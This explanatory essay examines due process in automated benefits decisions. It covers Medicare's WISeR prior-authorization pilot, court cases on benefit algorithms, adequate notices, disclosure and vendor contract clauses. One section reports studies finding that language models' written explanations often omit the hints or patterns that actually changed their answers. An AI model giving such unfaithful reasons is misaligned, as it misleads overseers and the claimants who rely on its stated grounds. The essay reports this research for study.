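A patient can appeal Medicare's refusal to pay after treatment, but not the company's earlier denial. A doctor who expects Medicare to refuse payment must warn the patient beforehand, and the patient may then owe the cost. A patient who cannot risk that bill may go without treatment and so never get a decision from anyone outside the company.

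### What one more denial is worth

For each denial that stands, CMS pays the company:

usual Medicare cost × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The usual cost is the average amount Medicare paid in that area for the service and anything billed with it, excluding the patient's share. The discount removes savings that WISeR did not produce, and equals the proportion of such claims that Medicare's contractors already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier depends on how many of the available points the company earns for accuracy, speed and other measures.

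In an invented example, the usual cost is $4,000 and the discount is 3%:

| What the company does | What CMS pays it |
|---|---|
| Approves the request | $0 |
| Denies it, with a quality score of at least 85% | $970 |
| Denies it, with a score of 60–84% | $921.50 |
| Denies it, with a score below 60% | $873 |
| Denies it, but the doctor wins on resubmission or appeal | $0, and the company repays anything it has already received |

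Suppose a denial costs the company $150 more than an approval, because a clinician has to review it and the doctor may resubmit. If a borderline denial has an even chance of standing, it still earns a company with a good quality score an average of $335 (half of $970, minus $150).

The quality multiplier applies to every payment in the quarter, so poor work on some cases reduces the payment for all of them. A company with 1,000 of these denials would lose $48,500 if its score dropped into the middle band and $97,000 if it dropped into the lowest. But it could make up the first loss with 53 additional denials and the second with 112, before handling costs. CMS can also impose stronger penalties by withholding payment or removing a company from the programme.

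CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that companies have a reason to get the first decision right, because they are paid only once however often a doctor resubmits and must cover the cost of every review. This incentive depends on doctors resubmitting. If a doctor or patient gives up, the company keeps its payment and nobody checks the denial. The company may also deny a request because of a technical error in the paperwork. The guide's payment criteria do not clearly rule out payment for such a denial, although CMS's shorter summary describes payment only for requests that fail Medicare's coverage rules.

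### The first year

In the first three months, two of the companies denied a combined total of more than 20,000 requests, and Virtix denied more than it approved. These figures come from records that EFF obtained by suing CMS in March 2026. EFF's *Complaint* (2026) also cites a Washington Post analysis of Texas. According to a summary by AASM, a professional body for sleep medicine, the company there approved 62% of requests initially and 84% "after human review". Since a clinician is supposed to review every denial before it goes out, the higher figure may include resubmissions. If both percentages cover the same requests, more than half of those initially denied were later approved.

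In the same analysis, the national approval rate for Medicare Advantage is 92%. That is a weak comparison, because CMS chose WISeR's services for their risk of waste and would expect a higher denial rate if the model were working. The reversals in Texas are more worrying, though some may have happened only because doctors sent better paperwork.

Appeals take longer, and EFF's list of the released records mentions no figures on appeal results. In June, Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data (Olsen 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

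There is more evidence about delays. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that in April, 16 hospitals in Washington State told their trade association that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. Doctors and patients interviewed for *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) called the trial "horrendous".

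CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March:

- **Genzeon** had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. It took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes.
- **Zyter** had sent no decision letters. It blamed technical problems and a late start, and said these had not affected its clinical reviews.
- **Virtix** had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS saw "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether it was following the programme's guidance.
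- **Innovaccer** had missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold payment.

Some of these problems have causes other than a motive to deny care. Before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that the company would approve every request automatically until the software worked, although approvals earn it nothing. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* attributes some of the delays to the Ohio portal and to a billing mismatch in Arizona, where doctors with Zyter's approval still did not get paid. The letters to Virtix are better evidence of a problem with the decisions themselves, but Hanson points out that they do not show that anyone lost care they needed.

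Hanson reports that in May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the document setting up WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. The office also found that CMS should have sent the document to Congress before it took effect. The conclusion about authority would help a claimant who argues that CMS delegated too much, though the claims contractors and CMS still control payment and appeals.

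Congress has not stopped the WISeR model. A House committee approved a ban on funding it in June, but the spending bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the model. A temporary spending law keeps WISeR running until at least 11 December, when that law expires. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027.

### The case for payment by savings

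CMS starts with doctors' opposing financial interest. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, so doctors can earn more by treating more. CMS cites estimates that waste makes up about a quarter of US health spending, and that traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value care in 2022. Unnecessary operations can also injure patients.

The agency's best evidence comes from its earlier use of prior authorization. After it began requiring approval for a group of outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and vein treatment, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. When it began requiring approval for regular non-emergency ambulance rides, an evaluation found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

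These results support prior authorization, but they do not show that reviewers need a share of the savings. CMS's regular contractors ran the earlier programmes, and CMS pays them for the cost of their work.

Critics also doubt that CMS needed WISeR to reduce some of the costs it targets. On the day the model began, CMS set a flat price for skin substitutes that should save nearly $20 billion a year, according to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*. A lower price reduces the cost of waste without delaying treatment, though it doesn't determine whether a particular patient needs the product. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden*, finds it ironic that CMS announced the model within days of celebrating private insurers' promise to reduce prior authorization.

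The two sides also disagree about how much human review protects patients. CMS says licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. EFF replies that AI recommendations often influence people, as they did in the experiments with caseworkers and recruiters. A clinician who reads the file before seeing the AI's recommendation protects patients much better than one who has two minutes to confirm it. In both cases, the clinician's employer earns money only when payment is denied.

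### When the decider has a financial stake

Due process requires an impartial decider. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor convicted a man of possessing alcohol during Prohibition and fined him $100. The mayor received $12 in costs for the conviction and would have received nothing for an acquittal. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the mayor had a direct, substantial financial interest in it.

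The financial interest can be less direct. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), Alabama's optometry board was considering whether to revoke the licences of optometrists who worked for a chain of shops. All the board's members were in private practice and might have gained customers if the chain's optometrists lost their licences. The Court upheld a ruling that disqualified the board.

WISeR's payments look more like the mayor's $12, because they depend on the result of each case. But a Medicare precedent helps the government. In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), private insurers called carriers processed claims under contract, and a patient who disputed a denial got a hearing before an officer the carrier chose. The Court unanimously upheld the arrangement. It presumed that the officers were fair and found no reason to think otherwise in the "absence of proof of financial interest on the part of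 the carriers".

| | *Schweiker* | WISeR |
|---|---|---|
| Whose money pays for care? | The government's | The government's |
| Whose coverage rules apply? | Medicare's | Medicare's |
| Who chooses the person deciding? | The carrier | The company |
| How does the government pay the company? | It covers the carrier's costs | It pays a share of the spending avoided |
| What can the patient do next? | Nothing, at that time, after the hearing | Appeal outside the company, but only after treatment |

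The difference in pay removes the main reason the Court gave for trusting the carriers' officers, but it does not prove that WISeR's clinicians are biased, because a clinician on a fixed salary gains nothing directly from a denial. A claimant's case would be much stronger if a company gave its clinicians bonuses or targets for denials.

The government would reply that *Schweiker* concerned a final hearing, while a WISeR company makes only the first decision. In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), the Court allowed a Labor Department office to use child labour penalties to offset its enforcement costs, because the office acted more like a prosecutor than a judge and an employer could get a fresh hearing before an independent judge. But no official in that case stood to profit personally. In *Ward v. Village of Monroeville* (1972), where fines supplied much of the village's income, the Court held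 that the chance of a new trial elsewhere did not excuse a first trial before the mayor.

A doctor who treats the patient, bills Medicare and appeals gets an independent decision, so *Marshall* is a fair comparison. It is a poor comparison for a patient who cannot afford treatment without approval, because the company's denial may be the only decision she gets. She has a stronger bias claim than the doctor, but she would have to show a property right in care that nobody has yet approved. *Sullivan* makes that difficult, because the Court held that injured workers had no such right to payment until someone had found their treatment reasonable and necessary. She would probably do better to sue CMS over the payment scheme than to sue the company, since claims against federal contractors face their own limits.

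CMS could remove most of the bias by paying a fixed fee for each review, whatever the result. Companies would have less reason to look for waste, so CMS would need to audit approvals as well as denials. If it kept payment by savings, it could charge companies a penalty equal to the payment whenever someone reversed a denial. In the invented example, the borderline denial would lose the company $150 on average instead of earning it $335. To discourage wrong denials that nobody contests, CMS would have to charge the same penalty for those its own auditors found.

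## Working out what notice, reasons and hearing are owed

A reviewer who gains nothing from a denial can still wrongly deny someone, so due process also covers what that person is told about the decision and how she can challenge it. The agency owes her these procedures, and so does any company that counts as a state actor.

### From *Goldberg* to *Mathews*

The starting point is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York City could not stop people's welfare payments without first holding a hearing, because someone who depends on welfare may have nothing to live on while she waits for a later hearing. She was also entitled to timely notice detailing the reasons, a chance to question hostile witnesses and speak to the person deciding, and an impartial decider who gave a reason and indicated the evidence for it. The city did not have to provide her with a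 lawyer.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the U.S. Supreme Court let the government stop disability benefits before a hearing. Those benefits do not depend on poverty, and officials decide them mostly from medical reports, which they can assess on paper. The Court told judges to weigh three factors:

- **The person's stake:** how much she would lose, and for how long.
- **The risk of error:** how often the existing procedure goes wrong, and how much an extra safeguard would help.
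- **The government's burden:** what the safeguard would cost in money and staff time.

Federal rules require Medicaid hearings to meet the *Goldberg* standards, so someone on Medicaid usually has a right to a hearing before the state ends her coverage. The three *Mathews v. Eldridge* factors then help settle narrower questions, such as which records she may see.

### Working the balance with numbers

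Suppose an agency runs 100,000 benefit claims through a fraud-detection system, and 2% of the claims are fraudulent. The system catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

Although the system flags only one honest claim in 20, about 73% of its flags are wrong because there are 49 honest claims for every fraudulent one.

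Each household receives $400 a month. Suppose the agency stops payment as soon as the system flags a claim, and half of the 4,900 honest households appeal and get their money back after three months. The other 2,450 give up and go six months without benefits before they reapply. Each loses $2,400, and together they lose $5.88 million.

The agency could instead have a caseworker check each flag before it stops any payment. If a check takes 90 minutes at $50 an hour, the checks cost $502,500. Payments continue for a month during the checks, sending another $720,000 to fraudulent claimants. The total is about $1.22 million. If the caseworkers catch every wrong flag, that is $250 for each honest household.

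If reviewers mostly defer to the system and release only 5% of the honest households, the agency spends the same amount but protects only 245 households, at about $5,000 each. So a careless check is a poor safeguard even if we count only the agency's own costs.

A more accurate system would also change the result. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest claims, 98 honest households would be at risk, and protecting them would cost about $8,800 each. A prompt hearing after the cut might then be enough for a benefit like Eldridge's, but *Goldberg* would still require the hearing first for welfare. Judges do not decide these cases by adding up dollars, since a family that cannot buy food for a month loses more than $400. An agency cannot do this calculation at all if it has never measured its rate of wrong flags.

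### Idaho's budget tool

Idaho used software to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities without having measured its errors. An assessor filled in a form about each person's needs, and the software adjusted a standard starting figure. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation.

In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, federal judge Winmill examined how the state had built the tool. Officials began with 3,512 participants' records, but so many had errors or gaps that the final calculation used only 733. The state's own staff estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. While participants could still request a human review, reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. People with strong cases were probably more likely to ask, so that figure overstates the overall error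 rate. The state had since abolished that review and had never checked how many budgets were too low.

Winmill applied the *Mathews* factors in 2016 and ordered the state to submit plans for four changes:

- It had to improve the tool and test it regularly.
- It had to define "health and safety", the undefined standard that people had to meet to get a higher budget.
- Before confirming a cut, it had to find a competent person who had agreed to help with the appeal.
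- It had to let participants see the assessor's scoring sheets and use them as evidence.

The publisher of the assessment booklet objected that copying would damage its business. Winmill replied that the state could release only the relevant pages, under a court order protecting them. He also reasoned that written standards would save money by making hearings shorter.

He also rejected the state's third attempt at a notice. The form let an assessor tick the same box whether she had seen a change herself or relied on somebody else's account, so a participant who disagreed would not know whose account to dispute. An earlier version had listed factors that "may have affected" the budget without identifying which ones had, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*.

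Replacing the tool has been harder than stopping the cuts. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that the state still has not introduced a fair new system, despite a 2016 settlement. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps a judge manage a case, to speed up the work. The ACLU represents the participants, so the state may see its progress differently.

### Arkansas, Houston and Wisconsin

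*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the state case against the formula that cut Tammy Dobbs's hours, concerned notice to the public. Arkansas law requires agencies to announce proposed rules and take comments on them. In 2017 the state's highest court upheld a temporary order against the formula because the state had probably not made clear to the public that an algorithm would replace nurses' judgment. Public notice lets doctors and disability groups find faults before anyone loses care, but an agency can read the comments and still adopt the same formula.

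In Houston, the secrecy of the ratings led a federal judge in 2017 to let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. The school district had also said that it could not correct one teacher's score without paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores. A hearing is of little use if the person conducting it has no practical way to correct the result.

Wisconsin's highest court was more tolerant of a secret formula in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence after the judge considered his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The company would not reveal how it weighed his answers. The court allowed judges to use such scores as long as a score did not determine the sentence. It also required each score to come with warnings that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups of offenders,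 that nobody had tested the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had found it more likely to rate minority offenders as high risk.

*Loomis* and the Houston ruling are compatible if the main question is how far the decision depended on the score. Loomis could check his own answers for mistakes, and the judge had other evidence. The Houston teachers could lose their jobs over a number they could not check. The warnings are a weak safeguard, however, because they don't specify how much a judge should discount the score, and the caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment could hardly tell good computer advice from bad.

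### Tennessee's Medicaid system

The most detailed recent findings on automated benefits come from *A.M.C. v. Smith*, a class action over TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme. The consulting firm Deloitte built software that applies the eligibility rules and can decide cases without a person. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that TennCare had violated due process, the Medicaid statute and disability law.

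Some errors began when the state moved old records into the new system in 2019. Michael Hill qualified in a category for adults disabled since childhood. The software put him in a different category, which counted more of his income, and then found that he earned too much. It merged DiJuana Davis's family with another family that had the same case number. TennCare's letters went to the wrong address, nobody replied, and the software ended coverage for Davis and her five children. She had to miss an operation that TennCare had already approved.

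TennCare's director argued that the software was designed to consider every category, and blamed wrong data, staff mistakes and other defects. The court answered that these were "ultimately TennCare's errors and mistakes". Deloitte was not a defendant.

The letters made the errors harder to find. In them, TennCare told people that it had considered them for different kinds of coverage, although the software could not reliably check some categories. Until December 2022, the only legal authority TennCare cited was a 95-page set of rules. It also didn't tell people that they could ask for an exception if they had a good reason for missing the appeal deadline. TennCare feared that mentioning exceptions would encourage late appeals, but the court held that people had a right to know about them.

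Many people could not get a hearing either. TennCare required them to raise a "valid factual dispute". One mother pointed out that she, her husband and one of their children had coverage, so her other two children should qualify too. TennCare closed their appeals without a hearing.

Between March 2019 and October 2022, TennCare received 88,604 timely appeals about renewals and terminations, and settled 84% of them in the enrollee's favour without a hearing. As with Idaho's reviews, the 84% figure overstates the error rate, and some people may have won by sending a missing document.

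The ruling decided only whether TennCare had broken the law. The court sent the parties to mediation over what the state must do about it, according to the Tennessee Justice Center, whose lawyers helped some of the claimants.

### Florida's termination letters

On 6 January 2026, Judge Marcia Morales Howard ruled in *Chianne D. v. Harris* that Florida's Medicaid termination notices violated due process (Bloomberg Government, *Florida Medicaid Termination Notices Ruled Inadequate*, 2026). The case concerned people who the state believed earned too much to qualify. The ruling did not depend on whether the state used AI, but Howard found many opportunities for both human and machine error.

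Avery, DeBriere and colleagues (2026), in *Case Explainer*, describe the ruling from the winning side. The notices used the heading "Medicaid" for several categories and did not give the household size or income the state had counted. Kimber Taylor's notice gave no reason. When she called, staff told her she earned too much, although she and her newborn son were entitled to coverage regardless of her income.

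Florida argued that people could get details from its call centre and that the law presumes everyone knows the rules. The call centre blocked 54% of calls, and callers who got through often waited more than an hour. Howard held that the state could not make people obtain an adequate notice for themselves.

### What an adequate notice contains

These rulings support most of the following list. The row on the computer's role goes further than they do.

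| What to include | Why |
|---|---|
| The decision, the date it takes effect and each person it affects | Howard required the decision and the people affected; without a date, nobody can act in time |
| The facts counted, such as household size and income, with the category and limit applied | Howard required these so that people could check the decision |
| What has changed, and the source of that information | Winmill required this for cuts to existing budgets |
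| The specific rule | The Tennessee court rejected the 95-page citation |
| How to appeal, how to keep benefits meanwhile and when a late appeal is possible | The Tennessee court required notice of the exceptions as well as the deadlines |
| How to see the records behind the decision | Winmill required access to the scoring sheets |
| What the computer did, and which official checked it | A person who knows this can challenge a faulty match or a careless review |

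In an invented case, Maria Ruiz and her two children receive food assistance. She works at a bakery. A fraud model flags her claim because a warehouse has also reported paying her wages, but she has never worked there. A bad notice might read:

> Our system has found a problem with your case. Your benefits will end on 1 June. Several factors may have affected this decision, including income and household changes. See Chapter 12 of the Benefits Rules. If you think we made a mistake about a fact, you may appeal.

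Ruiz cannot tell from this letter that anyone believes she has a second job. A good notice for the same case would be longer:

> We plan to stop food assistance for you, Ana and Luis on 1 June. You now receive $400 a month. The income limit for a household of three is $2,900 a month (Rule 12.4(b)). We counted $3,400 for April: $1,500 from Hill Bakery, which you reported, and $1,900 from Lakeside Warehouse, which you did not. Our only evidence of the second job is a wage report from Lakeside. A computer program flagged your claim because the wage records did not match your report. Dana Cole, a caseworker, read your file on 4 May and made this decision. We have not found that you committed fraud. If you did not work at Lakeside, or if anything else here is wrong, you can call Dana Cole on the number above. You can see the wage report and the program's record of your case free of charge. You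 have a right to a hearing and can appeal until 30 June. If you appeal by 31 May, your benefits will continue until we decide. If you miss a deadline for a good reason, such as not receiving this letter, you can tell us and we will consider a late appeal.

Ruiz can now see which fact to dispute, and that she is well below the limit without the Lakeside wages. The letter leaves out her fraud score. A sentence such as "your claim scored 74 and our cut-off is 70" would be accurate, but she could not learn from it what she had supposedly done. The agency should use the score to choose which files to check and base its decision on what the caseworker finds.

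### Citron's "technological due process"

The law professor Danielle Citron anticipated many of these problems in her 2008 article "Technological Due Process". One of her examples was a Colorado benefits system into which programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules. Because software applies a mistaken rule to everyone, she argued, hearings for individuals are not enough. She proposed that:

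- systems keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision
- hearing officers explain in detail how far they relied on a computer's decision
- agencies train those officers to recognise automation bias
- agencies publish their code, test it and let the public comment before they automate a policy

She also argued that the *Mathews* balance should count the benefit to everyone whose case goes through the same software. An expert's examination of the software may cost far more than one person's benefits are worth, but correcting a single rule can protect thousands of people.

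In Tennessee, an audit trail would have helped Hill by showing the wrong category and the income counted, and a lawyer who knew the rules could have spotted the mistake. It would have helped Davis less, because the notice inviting her to look at it would have gone to the wrong address. In Michigan, an audit trail for MiDAS would have exposed the rule that treated silence as fraud, and testing or public comment might have stopped that rule before the agency used it.

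The proposal is harder to apply to a model trained on past cases, because there may be no written rule to record. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell suggested in 2017 that people could instead receive a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the result. Ruiz might learn that the model would not have flagged her without the Lakeside wages. That would help her, but a counterfactual cannot show that the model's approach is lawful. A decision might also have many counterfactuals, and an agency could choose the least embarrassing one.

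*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, suggested cryptographic methods that let an agency prove it applied the same procedure to everyone without revealing the procedure. These methods could catch an official who secretly changed the rules for one person. They would not have helped Dobbs, because the same coding error affected everyone with her condition.

### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real reasons

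A language model can write a fluent reason for any decision, but the reason may not be what led to its recommendation. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* compares this with pretext, in which an official gives a lawful reason to hide the real one.

A language model's explanation of its answer can omit what influenced that answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) describes experiments that steered models towards wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. In one test, the correct answer to every example in the prompt was "(A)", and the models then tended to choose "(A)" on new questions. In another, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and one model's accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' explanations gave other grounds for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion.

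In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both are older models, and the team did not test benefits decisions. But a claimant's surname or an old fraud flag in her file could influence a model in much the same way without appearing in its explanation.

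How much this matters depends on the decision. If Ruiz's income is above the limit, she is ineligible whatever led the model to flag her, and an official can confirm that from the wage records and the rule. The official's finding is then the reason for the decision, and the model's explanation is only a guide to where to look. Whether she meant to deceive the agency can't be checked so simply. A caseworker who adopts the model's account of her motives may be passing on a reason that the model did not use, so, like Medicare's reviewers, he should read the file first.

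People also give false reasons for their decisions, sometimes without realising it. The Regulatory Review accepts this, but replies that officials swear an oath and work under civil service and transparency laws, none of which restrains a model. But a model is easier to test. An agency can run a thousand files through it twice, changing the surnames the second time, and count how many recommendations differ. A caseworker would remember the files, so the agency could not test one this way. The test can reveal bias across many cases, though it may not show what decided a particular case.

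### Whether more procedure slows benefits for everyone

Justice Hugo Black objected in his *Goldberg* dissent that if a government cannot easily stop paying someone, it will investigate her for longer before it starts paying. Staff who are conducting hearings also cannot process new applications.

Florida made a similar argument when it asked Howard to suspend her ruling during its appeal. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order on Motion to Stay* (2026) gives the state's estimates:

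| Task | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Revise the standard notices | $370,899.84, for 2,368 hours of work |
| Create corrected notices for people already cut off | $116,686.64, for 824 hours |
| Post the corrected notices | $936,000 |
| Pause terminations until the revised notices are ready | $14–16 million in the first month |

Florida expected the pause to last at least six months and cost well over $300 million. Howard accepted that the state could not recover this money, but found that it had not explained the six-month estimate and could reduce the cost by working faster. The state had known about the flaws since at least 2018. She refused to suspend the ruling, and in April the federal appeals court also refused, according to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case* (2026).

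The figures weaken the objection, at least for notices. Revising the letters would cost about 31 cents for each of the 1.2 million people the state had cut off without adequate notice. The pause is expensive because Florida must keep paying people who may no longer qualify, a cost it could have avoided by fixing the letters earlier.

Howard took the burden on staff seriously. Restoring everyone's coverage would have cost more than $300 million for a single month and occupied the staff who were rewriting the notices. She therefore preferred sending corrected notices to reinstating everyone, and gave the state more time to send them.

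Hearings and individual checks are a heavier burden. In the fraud example, checking 6,700 flags would take 10,050 hours, or about six full-time caseworkers. If the agency took them from its applications team, new claimants would wait longer. Approvals do not need the same checks, because nobody needs a hearing to contest one. Tennessee's software often approves people overnight. The agency can also demand a better model. If the vendor halved the rate of wrong flags on honest claims, caseworkers would have 2,450 fewer files to check, saving 3,675 hours.

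## Getting disclosure and writing public duties into contracts

An agency can write Maria Ruiz a clear letter only if it knows what its software did, and sometimes only the vendor knows. Outsiders can try to find out through a public-records request, a lawsuit or, if they face criminal charges, a demand to the prosecution. The agency can get the information more easily by insisting on it before signing the contract.

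### Public-records requests

The federal Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask an agency for its records, and every state has a similar law. A disability group can therefore request records about a care formula before it harms anyone. Vendors usually object under Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else.

The Supreme Court made the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential commercial information easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps. For decades, courts had generally required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court dropped that requirement and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner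 customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A vendor and an agency can therefore do much to limit what the public may see if the vendor routinely keeps its information private and the agency promises privacy in the contract.

Since 2016, an agency that withholds records under the exemption must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, though courts disagree about what harm counts. The exemption generally does not cover information the agency produced itself, so requesters are more likely to get the agency's override logs, test results and complaint files than the vendor's source code.

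For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 records requests to public bodies in 23 states about six widely used prediction programs. Only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania supplied both the formula, including the weight of each factor, and a substantial account of how the designers had developed it. Many agencies claimed trade secrecy too broadly, but Brauneis and Goodman concluded that missing records were a bigger obstacle.

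A records law cannot fix that, because it does not normally require an agency to create a document. It also may not cover logs stored only on a vendor's server. Brauneis and Goodman also thought that the public usually would not need the code if agencies recorded what a program was for, what data went into it and how well it had performed in tests.

### Discovery in a lawsuit

In the discovery stage of a lawsuit, each side can demand documents, even from a vendor that nobody has sued, and question witnesses under oath. In Michigan, discovery produced testimony about who had worked on the fraud notices and evidence that SAS's system had started too late to affect the plaintiffs.

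Before she can get discovery, a claimant must persuade a judge that her case is plausible, often without the records that would prove it. She then has to pay for experts, and the judge can refuse discovery requests that cost too much for the amount at stake. When someone asks a court to review a federal agency's decision, the judge normally considers only the file the agency compiled, so there may be no discovery.

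Even a successful demand for disclosure may yield little. The Houston teachers' expert, working with a company laptop, pen and paper, could study how SAS's formula was supposed to work, but would have struggled to recalculate hundreds of scores to check that it did.

Vendors have real reasons for secrecy. A competitor could copy a product that took years to build, and a fraudster could learn which answers avoid a flag. The training data may also include other people's medical or benefit records.

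A protective order addresses much of this by limiting who may see the material and what they may do with it. Companies in patent cases routinely show their source code to experts working for direct rivals. The federal court in northern California has a model order for such cases that lets the expert inspect the code on a secured computer without internet access and request printouts of limited portions. By that standard, SAS's laptop arrangement was normal, but allowing only handwritten notes was strict.

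The argument that disclosure would help fraudsters is reasonable for the cut-off in a live fraud model, but weak for a formula that sets hours of care, because people are entitled to know the rules for a benefit they are claiming. A protective order also keeps what the expert learns within the case, so the public doesn't learn it and the next claimant may have to seek the same disclosure.

### What criminal defendants can see

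Defendants have a stronger claim to this evidence because they may go to prison, but courts have disagreed about source code. TrueAllele, software made by Cybergenetics, estimates how likely it is that a mixed DNA sample includes a suspect's DNA. In 2015 a California appeals court let the company withhold the code from Martell Chubbs, who faced a murder charge, because he had not shown that he needed it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access under a protective order, although the company had said that one person would need about eight and a half years to read all 170,000 lines.

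A reviewer can find something important in a program without reading every line of its code. In 2016 a federal judge ordered New York City's crime laboratory to show its own DNA program to a defence expert. The expert found that the program dropped some data from its calculations, a step the laboratory had not disclosed. The laboratory maintained that its results were sound.

Defendants often need simpler information than source code. An error rate, for example, would have helped Robert Williams in Detroit more than the face recognition program's code. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), another New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a man accused of robbery information about the face recognition search that had led police to him, including the software's error rates.

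The law professor Rebecca Wexler argues that companies should have no special privilege to withhold trade secrets from criminal defendants, because protective orders already guard against misuse. A 2019 Idaho statute sets a similar rule for tools that assess defendants before trial. Their makers must open the records used to build and test them to public inspection, and cannot use trade secrecy to block a defendant's discovery request. A statute like this is better than litigating disclosure in each case, especially since most defendants plead guilty before any expert could examine the tool.

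### The clauses that matter

A contract can settle these questions before anyone loses a benefit.

| Clause | What it costs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Audit rights:** the agency or an independent tester may run its own test cases | Testers' fees and the vendor's staff time | An error like Arkansas's miscoding of cerebral palsy stays hidden until someone sues |
| **Logs:** the inputs, result, software version and official's response in each case | Storage, and protection for sensitive data | Nobody can tell whether officials reviewed the results or just approved them |
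| **Explanation:** the facts and rules behind each result, in words staff can put in a notice | Design work; some models may not qualify | Notices refer to factors that "may have affected" a decision, as Idaho's did |
| **Retention:** the vendor keeps logs and old versions until the time for appeals and lawsuits has passed | More storage, and upkeep of outdated software | An expert tests a version that never judged the claimant |
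| **Notice of changes:** the vendor announces an update and tests it on past cases first | Slower updates, so urgent security fixes need an exception | People's results change and the agency does not know why |
| **Waiver of secrecy in appeals:** the claimant and the person deciding can see how the system treated her case | A higher price, or fewer bidders | A hearing officer has to accept or reject a score that nobody can check |
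| **Indemnity:** the vendor pays for losses its errors cause | Insurance, which the vendor adds to its price | Taxpayers cover the vendor's mistakes |

Retention is hardest with general-purpose models. An agency that uses a model over the internet has no copy of it, and AI companies regularly retire old versions. If the developer will not keep a version running for several years, the agency needs a fuller log, including the exact instructions the model received. An expert will usually learn more from those instructions and a chance to run test cases than from the code.

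Notice of changes is useful even when an update improves the system. Suppose an agency re-runs 2,000 old files through a new version and 60 recommendations change, 45 for the better and 15 for the worse. The new version is more accurate overall, but at that rate it would make about 750 new mistakes across 100,000 claims. Staff can read the 15 bad files to see whether those people have something in common, such as the same disability.

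The waiver can be narrow enough for a vendor to accept. For example:

> If a person appeals a decision made using the system, the vendor will let her, her representative and the hearing officer see the data, rules, instructions and test results that bear on her case. The vendor will not refuse on grounds of trade secrecy, but may ask the hearing officer to limit copying and further disclosure.

An indemnity clause protects an agency only up to the cap on the vendor's liability. Suppose an agency pays a vendor $2 million a year, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If a coding error costs 4,000 people $1,500 each in lost care, the total is $6 million, and the agency bears $4 million of it even if the vendor admits the mistake. Unlimited liability would drive away small suppliers. A fairer clause would set a higher cap and make the vendor liable only for what it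 controlled, leaving the agency responsible for a cut-off it chose itself.

All these promises are between the vendor and the agency. In Michigan, the claimants' warranty claims failed because the state, rather than the claimants, had bought the software. A contract should therefore say that the people whose cases the system decides may enforce the clauses on explanation and appeals. Vendors will resist this more than any item in the table, because thousands of people could then bring claims against them instead of one customer.

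### What federal buyers must ask for

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued two memos that cover part of this list. M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, have trained people oversee it and give anyone it harms a way to seek human review. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver.

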